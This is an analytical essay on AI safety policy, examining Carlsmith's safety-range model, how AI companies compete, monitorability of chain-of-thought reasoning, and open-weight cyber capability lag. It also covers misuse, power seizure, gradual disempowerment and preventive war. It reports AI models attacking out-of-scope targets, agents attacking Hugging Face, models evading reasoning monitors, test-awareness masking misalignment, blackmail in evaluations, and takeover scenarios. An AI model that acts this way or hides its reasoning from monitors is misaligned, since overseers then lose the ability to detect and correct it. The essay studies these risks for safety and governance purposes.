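Opponents of a slowdown argue that a firm or country that holds back will fall behind. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this argument to the investors Marc Andreessen and Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. The models partly support it. A leader can lose by pacing alone, one restrained developer achieves little, and a national ceiling can make the world less safe. But these results concern a firm or country slowing down alone, so they are a reason to want rules that also bind rivals. Opponents of such rules have to show that nobody can enforce them or that the danger is too small to justify them.

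Other critics worry that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz among them. A company that already has a frontier model might welcome a rule that makes it hard for anyone else to build one. Costly audits and safety requirements could have the same effect, because a large company can afford them more easily than a new one.

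The formal models do little to address this worry. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' combined payoff and leaves out prices and the benefits to customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, the firms earn more by pacing together, so their support for a slowdown doesn't show that it would be good for the public. Neither paper allows new companies to enter. The finding that fewer competitors are safer would also be very convenient for existing companies.

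Gan recognises part of the problem. He wants competition authorities to treat rules about safety and the speed of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. He notes that even the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns.

A rule could also restrain the leaders without stopping smaller companies from catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement, the leader holds back at some point while the firm behind it keeps developing at full speed until it catches up. A regulator could similarly limit how far any company advances beyond the current safety range, rather than decide which companies may train large models. This would partly address the concern about incumbents, but a smaller company would still need safety methods good enough for the systems it builds, and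 might need the leaders to share theirs.

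## What a single scale of capability hides

A regulator can limit how far companies advance beyond the safety range only if it can tell which systems lie beyond it. This is easy on Carlsmith's diagram, where every system has a single level of capability and the range ends at a single level. In a footnote, Carlsmith lists what the diagram leaves out:

- Capability and the safety range both have many dimensions.
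- Developing a system is different from deploying it.
- Keeping a system safe is different from getting useful work out of it.
- A developer that is able to act safely may choose not to.
- Risks differ in probability, and rogue behaviour differs in severity.
- The risks that different developers create may interact.
- Being "able" to do something safely depends on a standard.

Some of these only make the diagram harder to draw, but others change what a developer or a regulator should do.

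### Equal capability, unequal safety

The most serious problem with a single scale is that it leaves out how a developer built a system, what the system is allowed to do and who uses it. Safety depends on all three, so one system can be within the safety range while an equally capable one is outside it.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several agent-safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Two of these, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B, score almost the same on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (33.3% and 33.2%). Mixtral was much less safe in a test that gives agents harmful tasks, where it met 76% of the criteria for completing them and Claude 3 Haiku met 19%. But the two were about equally good at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, with Claude 3 Haiku at 77% and Mixtral at 78%.

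GPQA measures knowledge rather than skill at using tools, and the harmful-task test counts a failed attempt as safe, so part of the difference could come from poor tool use. Across the whole group, models with similar GPQA scores still differed in safety.

Instructions can matter as much as training. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test of whether models would attack out-of-scope targets in simulated cybersecurity tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. It did so substantially less often when researchers told it that anything they had not listed was out of scope, although its capability had not changed.

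A system's safety also depends on who uses it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that safety emerges from interactions between systems, users and contexts. OpenAI apparently agrees to some extent, since it trained Astra to be able to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. According to Help Net Security, the company also adapts its safeguards to each system's capabilities and operating environment.

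This evidence is compatible with Carlsmith's definition, because a developer can build a careless system at a capability level where it could have built a safe one, and because his scale also includes permissions. But the evidence means a regulator cannot tell from a capability score whether a particular system is safe, so someone has to examine the system and its surroundings.

### From a limit to a region

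Carlsmith replies that his model extends naturally to many dimensions, where the goal is to avoid unsafe regions of capability space. The limit then becomes a boundary around a safe region, and a developer has to keep all its systems inside it.

Suppose capability has two dimensions, autonomy (how long a system can work without guidance) and hacking skill, each on an invented scale from 0 to 10. A highly autonomous system that knows little about hacking can't break into much, while a system that is very good at hacking but waits for approval at every step gives people many chances to stop it. In this example, the developer can handle any system safely as long as its autonomy multiplied by its hacking skill is at most 20.

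| System | Autonomy | Hacking skill | Average | Product | Within the safe region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 18 | Yes |
| Hacker | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 18 | Yes |
| All-rounder | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | No |
| Expert in both | 9 | 9 | 9 | 81 | No |

The all-rounder is unsafe even though its average capability is lower than the planner's or the hacker's. Any limit on average capability that allows those two must also allow the all-rounder, but the region allows them and excludes it. The reply therefore works as far as the definition of safety is concerned.

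Real thresholds already combine dimensions in this way. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the Critical level for cybersecurity requires autonomy as well as hacking skill. Astra meets it because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

OpenAI otherwise judges each kind of capability separately. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's November assessment, which rates both new models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra High for AI self-improvement. Separate thresholds are easy to apply, but they fit a region like the one in the table badly. If autonomy and hacking skill have the same limit, any limit above about 4.5 would allow some unsafe systems, and a limit of 4.5 would rule out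 both the planner and the hacker.

When capability is a region, "ahead" and "behind" also no longer have a single meaning. If one company owns the planner and its rival owns the hacker, neither is ahead. The models of competition only work with a leader and a follower, so it is unclear how to apply a rule under which the leader waits for the other company to catch up.

The safety margin has the same problem, because it depends on which capability improves. The planner can gain 1 unit of autonomy before it leaves the safe region, but only about 0.2 units of hacking skill. A company that watches a general capability index could see almost no change while a small improvement in hacking moved its system outside the safe region. The company also has to consider systems that work together, as the agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. If it owns both the planner and the hacker, it could let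 one direct the other and get something close to the expert in both.

Ranking systems by the product would restore a single scale, but it would measure danger rather than capability. Trends in general capability would then be a poor guide to when a company will reach the limit, and forecasting that date is one of the main uses of the original diagram.

### Training, internal use and release

A model's position can also differ between development and deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company deploys a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

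During training, OpenAI is less certain that a model is aligned, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. IT之家 reports that the risk rises when employees begin to use the model, because they may give it access to the internet and to the company's messages and code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on controls over what it can do. For research workloads, the company has built a "Control Room" that can stop further model output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

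Carlsmith's scale includes permissions, so the diagram can treat the model in training, in use by employees and on sale to the public as three systems. The advice is still to keep all three within the safety range. But a rule that covers only one stage can miss a danger at another. OpenAI's September guidelines, for example, cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express. A model could satisfy them throughout training and still be unsafe with an employee's permissions.

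### Safe but not useful

A developer could run a powerful system with no network connection and checks so strict that it does no harm but also hardly any useful work. The system would be within the safety range but wouldn't help extend it. Carlsmith calls getting a system to do the work people want "elicitation", and a more detailed version of his model would separate elicitation from safety.

*The Checklist* (2024) is Sam Bowman's personal view of what Anthropic, where he leads a technical safety research group, must achieve. Two of its separate goals are to get a lot of useful work out of AI systems without anything going wrong, and to build safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a system tried to cause it. Bowman would not be satisfied with methods that require extensive monitoring by experts, because Anthropic will need to deploy such systems widely to share their benefits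 and stay in business.

The difference matters most for the plan to use AI labour on safety, because a longer safety range adds little if developers can't get good research from the extra systems it covers. A developer that wants this help also has to work on elicitation, even though the diagram doesn't show that work as progress.

### Inside the line is not the same as safe enough

A fixed standard, such as a 1% chance of losing control, reduces a range of probabilities to a single cutoff. The standard may vary even within a company. OpenAI has a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), and notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore be within the limit under one document and outside it under the other.

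The line also doesn't show that a developer inside it may still have reason to make its systems safer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) measures reliability in "nines". A system that avoids failure with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. For many products, the remaining risk is acceptable beyond a certain level of reliability. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no such level exists for permanent catastrophes, because each additional nine makes the expected lifetime of civilization ten times longer. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is about 100 years, and at 0.1% it is about 1,000.

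They conclude that the returns to reducing risk do not diminish steeply, but this depends on the time period. Cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of surviving the next 50 years from 61% to 95%. Cutting it again to 0.01% raises that chance only to 99.5%. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will therefore see less reason to keep reducing the risk than someone who gives great weight to the distant future.

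The severity of harm also changes priorities. A system that often deletes files and one that very rarely seizes control of a power grid need different precautions, but a single threshold for loss of control would flag only the second. Developers can draw a separate line for each level of harm. This makes the diagram more crowded, but staying within each line is still sensible advice.

### Choosing an unsafe method

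A developer that knows a safe method may still use a cheaper or more powerful one. A recent choice at OpenAI shows how this could happen. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* (2026), OpenAI changed its models' architecture so they can think longer before writing each piece of their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that people and automated monitors read. The change seems to make the models more capable but may make their reasoning less transparent.

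Researchers had warned about this kind of trade-off. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues) described readable reasoning as a promising but fragile opportunity for oversight, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki was a co-author.

Other developers may copy such a choice. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed mainly because OpenAI's move could normalize the technique, and companies might extend it until people could not read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn’t go further", others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. One company's design could therefore shorten its rivals' safety range, even if its own model never causes harm.

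Bowman proposes the LeCun Test for policies that must work on unwilling developers. In the hypothetical case, another frontier company adopts a copy of the policy as binding and puts someone in charge who thinks concerns about the safety of advanced AI are mostly nonsense. A well-written policy should still make the company behave safely, or at least ensure that any failure is visible and that someone is accountable for it. By this test, a policy that only caps capability is too weak. An adequate policy also has to specify how companies build and run systems below the cap.

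### When the frontier moves the limit

The diagram shows the frontier and the limit as separate lines, but an advance in capability can reduce the safety range. OpenAI reported such a case when it released Astra in September 2026. Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed, but it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

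The loss matters because OpenAI uses written reasoning as evidence in its safety cases and to detect misbehaviour. If the same monitors reveal less, OpenAI can safely handle less capability. Astra could still be safer than Sol overall, and OpenAI considers it better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

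If Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol but monitors missed more than twice the share of its failures, more failures would go unnoticed with Astra. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol misbehaves 20 times and monitors miss 10%, while Astra misbehaves 10 times and they miss 30%. Two failures go unnoticed with Sol and three with Astra. OpenAI therefore needs to measure both how often each model misbehaves and what share of its failures monitors miss. Fewer flags may mean only that the monitors detected less.

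OpenAI expects the trend to continue. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examined how well models reason without writing and how far they can control what they write. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately, were better at unwritten reasoning, and some architecture changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

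Crossing a capability threshold would tend to weaken one of the safeguards the developer relied on below it, which complicates OpenAI's proposal to define thresholds mainly by perplexity. A safety case would have to be based on the monitoring that will work after the threshold is crossed, rather than on what works now.

The connection is not fixed. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* covered OpenAI's finding in March that the models of that time had very little control over their reasoning, which OpenAI then considered encouraging. Developers may also find other ways to monitor models, such as inspecting their internal activity. Astra did not make Sol harder to monitor, so OpenAI can still use the older methods on the older model, but fewer methods carry over to the next system.

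Advances at the frontier can also make older systems less safe. A sandbox may hold a model securely until someone uses a newer model to find a flaw in the sandbox. An attacker might then exploit that flaw with a weaker system.

### When safety research moves the frontier

Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, an effect Hendrycks and Mazeika called "capabilities externalities" in 2022. One of their examples is training a model on people's preferences, which may make it behave more as people want but also makes it more capable, because people prefer cleverer answers. Research on truthfulness has the same problem if it increases a model's accuracy along with its honesty.

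Gains in capability can also improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, makes models more accurate and improves several measures of their robustness. Systems that plan further ahead can do harder tasks and might also avoid irreversible actions. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers test each method's effect on general capability as well as on safety, and look for methods that improve the balance between the two.

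Two years later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests correlated highly with general capability. A developer could therefore appear to make safety progress just by building a more capable model. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check of their idea.

More recent results depend on the kind of safety measured. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge completed more of the ordinary tasks, with a correlation of +0.60. The same models avoided blackmail and leaks less often in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the team expanded the group from 21 models to 40, and one cannot tell from the data whether the change was real. Wang and colleagues treat the whole analysis as exploratory.

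*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, describes capability and safety as only partly correlated. It reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater general capability alone would predict. This supports the diagram, because safety research could do little to change the margin if the limit and the frontier always rose together.

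None of these studies measures how much capability a piece of safety research adds. Researchers would have to follow the 2022 advice and test each method's effect on both safety and capability. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers tested whether their methods damaged general capability, but the relevant question here is whether a safety method improves it. Such an improvement isn't always bad, since companies adopt a safety method more readily if it also makes their product better.

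The invented example from the beginning shows how much these connections matter. It has a margin of 12 units, a frontier that gains 10 units a year and a limit that gains 6. The next table gives the number of years until the frontier reaches the limit. In the third column, every unit of capability lowers the limit by 0.2 units. In the last column, every unit of safety progress beyond the original 6 adds 0.3 units to the frontier.

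| Case | No connection | Capability lowers the limit | Extra safety research adds capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Safety research adds 2 more units a year to the limit | 6 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Frontier gains 2 fewer units a year | 6 | 3.3 | 6 |

If capability doesn't affect the limit and safety research doesn't affect capability, a unit of restraint and a unit of safety research delay the date equally. If capability also lowers the limit, a unit of restraint delays the date as much as 1.2 units of safety research, because it keeps the frontier lower and avoids the loss of oversight. If safety research adds capability, restraint also delays it more. Someone who uses the simple diagram to choose between them will therefore undervalue restraint when either effect is strong.

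### A plan that assumes risk follows capability

Bowman's practical plan makes the same kind of simplification. He divides the coming years into three chapters according to the capability of the strongest models. The second begins when AI could replace people in all remote-friendly jobs, including AI research, and the third when it is broadly superhuman. He assigns each chapter a level of protection defined in Anthropic's scaling policy, up to ASL-5 for the third. He acknowledges that this structure assumes that risk and capability "track each other in a relatively predictable way".

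The record of 2025 and 2026 fits this assumption fairly well for hacking. In the UK institute's simulations, the share of runs in which a model completed an attack on outside targets rose from 0% for GPT-5.5, in a smaller set of tests, to 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for Astra. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites preliminary evidence from several tests by other groups that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own. OpenAI said in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with capability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

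A single scale of capability fits motives and behaviour less well. Astra did better than Sol on most of OpenAI's alignment measures, and GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of them. thezvi objects that newer models are more aware of being tested, so equal scores may hide a decline in alignment. If he is right, the tests can't show whether alignment is getting better or worse. Within the companies that Wang and colleagues examined, the correlation between capability and safety was positive in some and negative in others, and averaged close to zero.

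These results are compatible if capability mostly determines how much damage a system could do, while training and safeguards have more influence on how often it misbehaves. For instance, if a new model misbehaves half as often but each failure does three times the damage, the expected damage rises by half. A more capable model can therefore be more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often, but a developer can't predict by how much from capability alone. Pachocki made a similar point when Astra came out, saying that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (quoted in Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

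Bowman's plan depends only partly on the assumption. Anthropic defined its levels by the protection a system needs, so a model that proves more dangerous than expected can move to a higher level early. He also takes his list of goals more seriously than the chapters. The dates are the vulnerable part, because a company that prepares ASL-5 protections for the arrival of superhuman AI would be late if a narrower system needed them first.

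### Which omissions change the advice

Probability, severity and the stages of a model's life mostly make the safety range and capability frontier harder to draw on a single scale. A developer can choose a standard for each kind of harm, treat each stage as a separate system, and still follow Carlsmith's rule of keeping the frontier within the range.

The other omissions matter for different decisions. A developer should test particular combinations of skills and permissions, because a small change in one can matter more than a large rise in general capability. Before adopting a more powerful design, it should consider how much oversight it will lose. Regulators should control how companies build systems as well as how capable the systems are. A developer that hopes to use AI labour for safety must be able to get good work from its systems as well as keep them from doing harm.

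## Dangers that do not come from the leading model

Most of this advice is for companies with the strongest models and their regulators. Carlsmith built his model of AI risk around loss of control but thinks it extends to other risks that grow with capability. Misuse by criminals and terrorists is one such risk, since a more capable system can help with a worse attack. But they often use a model other than the leading one. Other people eventually build or obtain systems just as capable, and some of these people are much less careful than the first developer.

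### How far behind the open models are

The most direct route is through open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the leading closed models since January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open model can count as caught up even if its estimated score is slightly lower. If the open model must score higher, the lag grows to six months.

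The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also cannot score models that companies do not release.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older.

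AISI regards the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had only a few of them. It also made no special effort to bring out the open models' abilities, so the real lag could be a little shorter. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI just tried again a few times.

Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of about 5.7 months, from a study by Lyptus Research. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) bases its estimate on the newer GLM-5.3. The methods differ too much to tell whether the gap is closing. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at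 hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Theft could eliminate the lag. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. A government that steals a model gets the leader's capability but not necessarily its safety methods or caution.

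### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The buffer is temporary because a given level of capability becomes cheaper to reproduce, even as the cost of training the best model rises. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, systems that could run on consumer graphics chips in August 2025 matched the best models from a year or less before. Toner therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Only a few companies can reach the frontier at any time, but the number of people who can reach a fixed capability keeps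 growing. Carlsmith's rule about the capability frontier is a frontier policy, while preventing misuse requires policies aimed at fixed capabilities.

Suppose a new model can break into software that hospitals use, and it takes nine months to replace that software everywhere. Open-weight models gain the same ability after four months. If the replacement starts when the ability first appears, hospitals remain vulnerable for five months, however carefully the leading developer handled its own model. In general:

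exposure = time to deploy the defence − lag − advance warning

If the result is negative, the defence is ready in time. The table varies the example, and all its figures are in months.

| Case | Advance warning | Lag | Time to deploy the defence | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Open models take longer to catch up | 0 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| A forecast gives three months' warning | 3 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
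| The same forecast, with open release delayed by two months | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Defenders wait until the open model appears | −4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

Toner recommends lengthening the buffer with better forecasts and with limited delays before capabilities become widely available. The leading developer can help with both, for instance by showing defenders a dangerous capability before releasing the model. If it keeps the model secret, its rivals may catch up before defenders have started preparing.

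Her suggestions for using the buffer, many of which don't require AI, include training for the companies that run critical infrastructure, defensive tools built with the best available AI, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiles of protective equipment.

She doubts that buffers will be enough if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every six months, each defence takes nine months, and defenders can work on only one at a time. If open models lag closed ones by four months, the first capability leaves people exposed for five months, the second for eight and the third for eleven. The backlog grows even though the lag stays the same.

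Part of the deployment time comes after somebody has written the fix. In October, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Publishing the fixes had shown attackers where the flaws were. Defenders who write fixes faster therefore gain less than they might expect unless they also deliver the fixes faster.

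People called the wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees this as when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. He considers the strain on emergency response teams a sign that the system is working. The disclosures alone don't show how much open models contributed, but they suggest that there are too few skilled people when many repairs are urgent at once.

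The frontier has since moved again. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if a lag of four to seven months also applies here, open models could do the same between January and April 2027. But AISI cautions that its lag estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce the largest recent jumps.

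The network was also easier to attack than a real one. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), no security team responded to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, the typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments, though it does not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

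### The least careful developer

Developers differ in skill and caution, so the spread of capabilities to more developers changes what a civilization can do safely. A capability level is within a civilization's safety range only if everyone who can reach it will handle it safely, or the world can withstand the consequences when somebody doesn't.

Let W be the highest level of capability that the world could withstand in careless hands. A developer's system is acceptable if its capability is below either the developer's own limit or W. The civilization's safety margin is the smallest margin of any developer or user. The next table uses invented units.

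| Who | Most capable system they can run | Limit of what they handle safely | Margin if W = 30 | Margin if W = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 60 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Rival company | 50 | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Least careful users of open models | 45 | 10 | −15 | 5 |

When W is 30, the civilization's margin is −15, even though the leading company is comfortably within its range. If that company raises its own limit from 70 to 90, the civilization's margin stays at −15 because nothing changes for anyone else. If it shares its methods and the rival's limit rises to 55, the rival is safe but the users of open models still aren't. Stronger defences that raise W to 50 bring all three within the range, though the rival has no room to spare.

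The civilization's range can also shrink without anybody becoming less skilful. Level 45 was within the range while only the leading company could build a system at that level, but it left the range when careless users obtained one.

The least careful user matters more than the average one because a single success may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 1,000 groups have access to a catastrophic capability and each has an independent 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one uses it that year is about 63%.

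Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, recommend work that would raise W. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. As the number of developers grows, it becomes harder to control which systems people build and how those systems spread. Such control also prevents beneficial uses.

Some governments might still prefer to stop the spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* notes that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable partly because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed kept falling, until the traces in the soil made anyone with enough land a suspect. She expects attempts to contain a fixed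 level of AI capability indefinitely to become similarly invasive and ineffective. But she supports short delays, which preserve some of the buffer without permanent surveillance.

Open models can also strengthen the world's defences. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. If so, giving both sides the same model helps the attacker first. The attacker's advantage is speed, so it could shrink if hospitals no longer had to update their systems one by one.

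Toner does not claim that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that seek power themselves. People have a lot of experience with the misuse of dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than they are. So for loss of control, W may stop rising at some level of capability. Beyond that level, the civilization's range would depend entirely on the least careful developer.

### Obedient systems and concentrated power

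Misuse by outsiders requires some changes to Carlsmith's diagram, but each dangerous skill still becomes available at some level of capability. Other dangers have no such threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Carlsmith's model describes only one of these, takeover by misaligned AI. The other four are misuse of aligned systems to seize power, preventive war, accumulating disruption, and a gradual takeover by systems that individually do what people ask. Technical alignment removes only the first danger, although aligned systems might help people deal with the rest.

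A group could seize power if its AI gave it a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. This advantage may depend more on the gap between competitors than on the capability of the leading system. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a level-30 system might dominate rivals at level 15 but not at level 29. One could define a range for this danger as the largest lead that is safe for anyone to hold, but it would limit the difference between two frontiers rather than the height of one. Diffusion puts dangerous tools in more hands, but it reduces this particular danger by making it harder for anyone to dominate.

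Better control of AI systems could make it easier for people to use them to seize power. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders. An AI system that might rebel is unreliable too, so safety research that makes it dependable removes an obstacle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the risks of takeover by AI and by people using AI may be anti-correlated, since evidence that AI won't take over by itself may raise the probability that people use it to take over.

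Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of loss of control and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance that the owners seize power. The total risk is 24%. If safety research cuts the chance of loss of control to 5%, but the chance of the owners seizing power otherwise rises to 12% because the systems are now more useful to a dictator, the total still falls to about 16%. The research increases the total risk only if that second chance rises above 20%. Even then, severity matters to the comparison, because a seizure of power by people may be less bad than extinction.

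Safety research could also reduce both risks if it taught systems to refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. But owners decide how to train their systems, so someone outside the company would have to check that training. In a footnote about enhanced humans, Carlsmith says that people are comfortable with human motives mainly because civilization limits what any individual can do. He does not think history shows people routinely refusing to take over when they have the chance. The same seems true of owners of very capable machines, so laws and rival institutions have to limit what those owners can do.

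### Losing influence without losing control

In the gradual takeover, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), people make individually reasonable decisions that together transfer power to AI systems until institutions no longer respond to human feedback. For example, a company hands its purchasing to AI because its competitors did, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the staff can't keep up otherwise. The Singapore Consensus counts passive loss of this kind as loss of control, but Carlsmith's model is about a developer's systems going wrong, and in this scenario every system does what it is told.

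A limit on capability is poorly suited to the danger from delegation, because people could go on delegating to existing systems for decades even if the frontier stopped moving. Rules could instead limit the share of decisions that people delegate, or require that people be able to take back a function they have delegated. These rules would apply to institutions, and they might differ between a bakery and a central bank.

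Extending the safety range could make the gradual takeover more likely, because people delegate more to systems they trust and have less reason to check their work. On the other hand, reliable systems could help people notice what they are giving up and agree on what to keep. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that technical progress alone can stop a gradual transfer of power in which everyone takes part voluntarily.

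### Disruption that accumulates

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Kasirzadeh (2025) for a different slow danger, in which rapid advances cause one disruption after another. Each weakens society's ability to cope with the next, until several systems fail together and cannot recover.

Here the speed of change matters most. Suppose each generation of AI causes 10 units of disruption, and society repairs 6 units a year and breaks down once it has 20 units of unrepaired damage. With a new generation every year, the damage grows by 4 units a year and reaches the breaking point after about five years. With a new generation every two years, society repairs all the damage before the next generation arrives and never breaks down, even though it eventually gets the same technology. This example is too optimistic about the fast case, because the damage would also slow repairs.

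One could therefore define a range of safe speeds, but nobody has a good measure of disruption or of how much a society can absorb. The closest thing in Carlsmith's model is backdrop capacity, which has no axis on his diagram. Slowing the frontier helps more directly than extending the safety range. Extending the range helps to the extent that loss-of-control incidents are among the disruptions, but it makes matters worse if developers use the larger range to release new systems faster, even though they still obey Carlsmith's rule.

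### Preventive war

A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an attack is particularly likely if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. The danger depends on what governments believe, so a war could start over a system that doesn't exist yet or that would never have given anyone such an advantage. A red line for this danger would be at whatever capability the threatened country can't tolerate, and that country has reasons to keep the level vague.

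AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence at lower levels of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways:

- Swarms of autonomous weapons could attack command systems or provoke escalation without clearly crossing a nuclear red line.
- Better intelligence analysis could reveal where submarines and missiles are, which would make a disarming first strike more feasible.
- AI-assisted decisions could shorten the time available to correct a mistake or call the other side.

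Some of these dangers require only narrow military systems, which may be far from the frontier of general AI capability. For example, a state that believes a rival can find its submarines may put its nuclear forces on higher alert, even if the rival cannot find them.

Better safety methods can raise or lower the risk of war, depending on whether they are shared. If one country perfects them in secret, its rivals have more to fear, because it can use its strongest systems with confidence. Sharing the methods gives everyone less reason to fear that somebody's AI will escape. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include joint safety research among the kinds of cooperation rival states could attempt.

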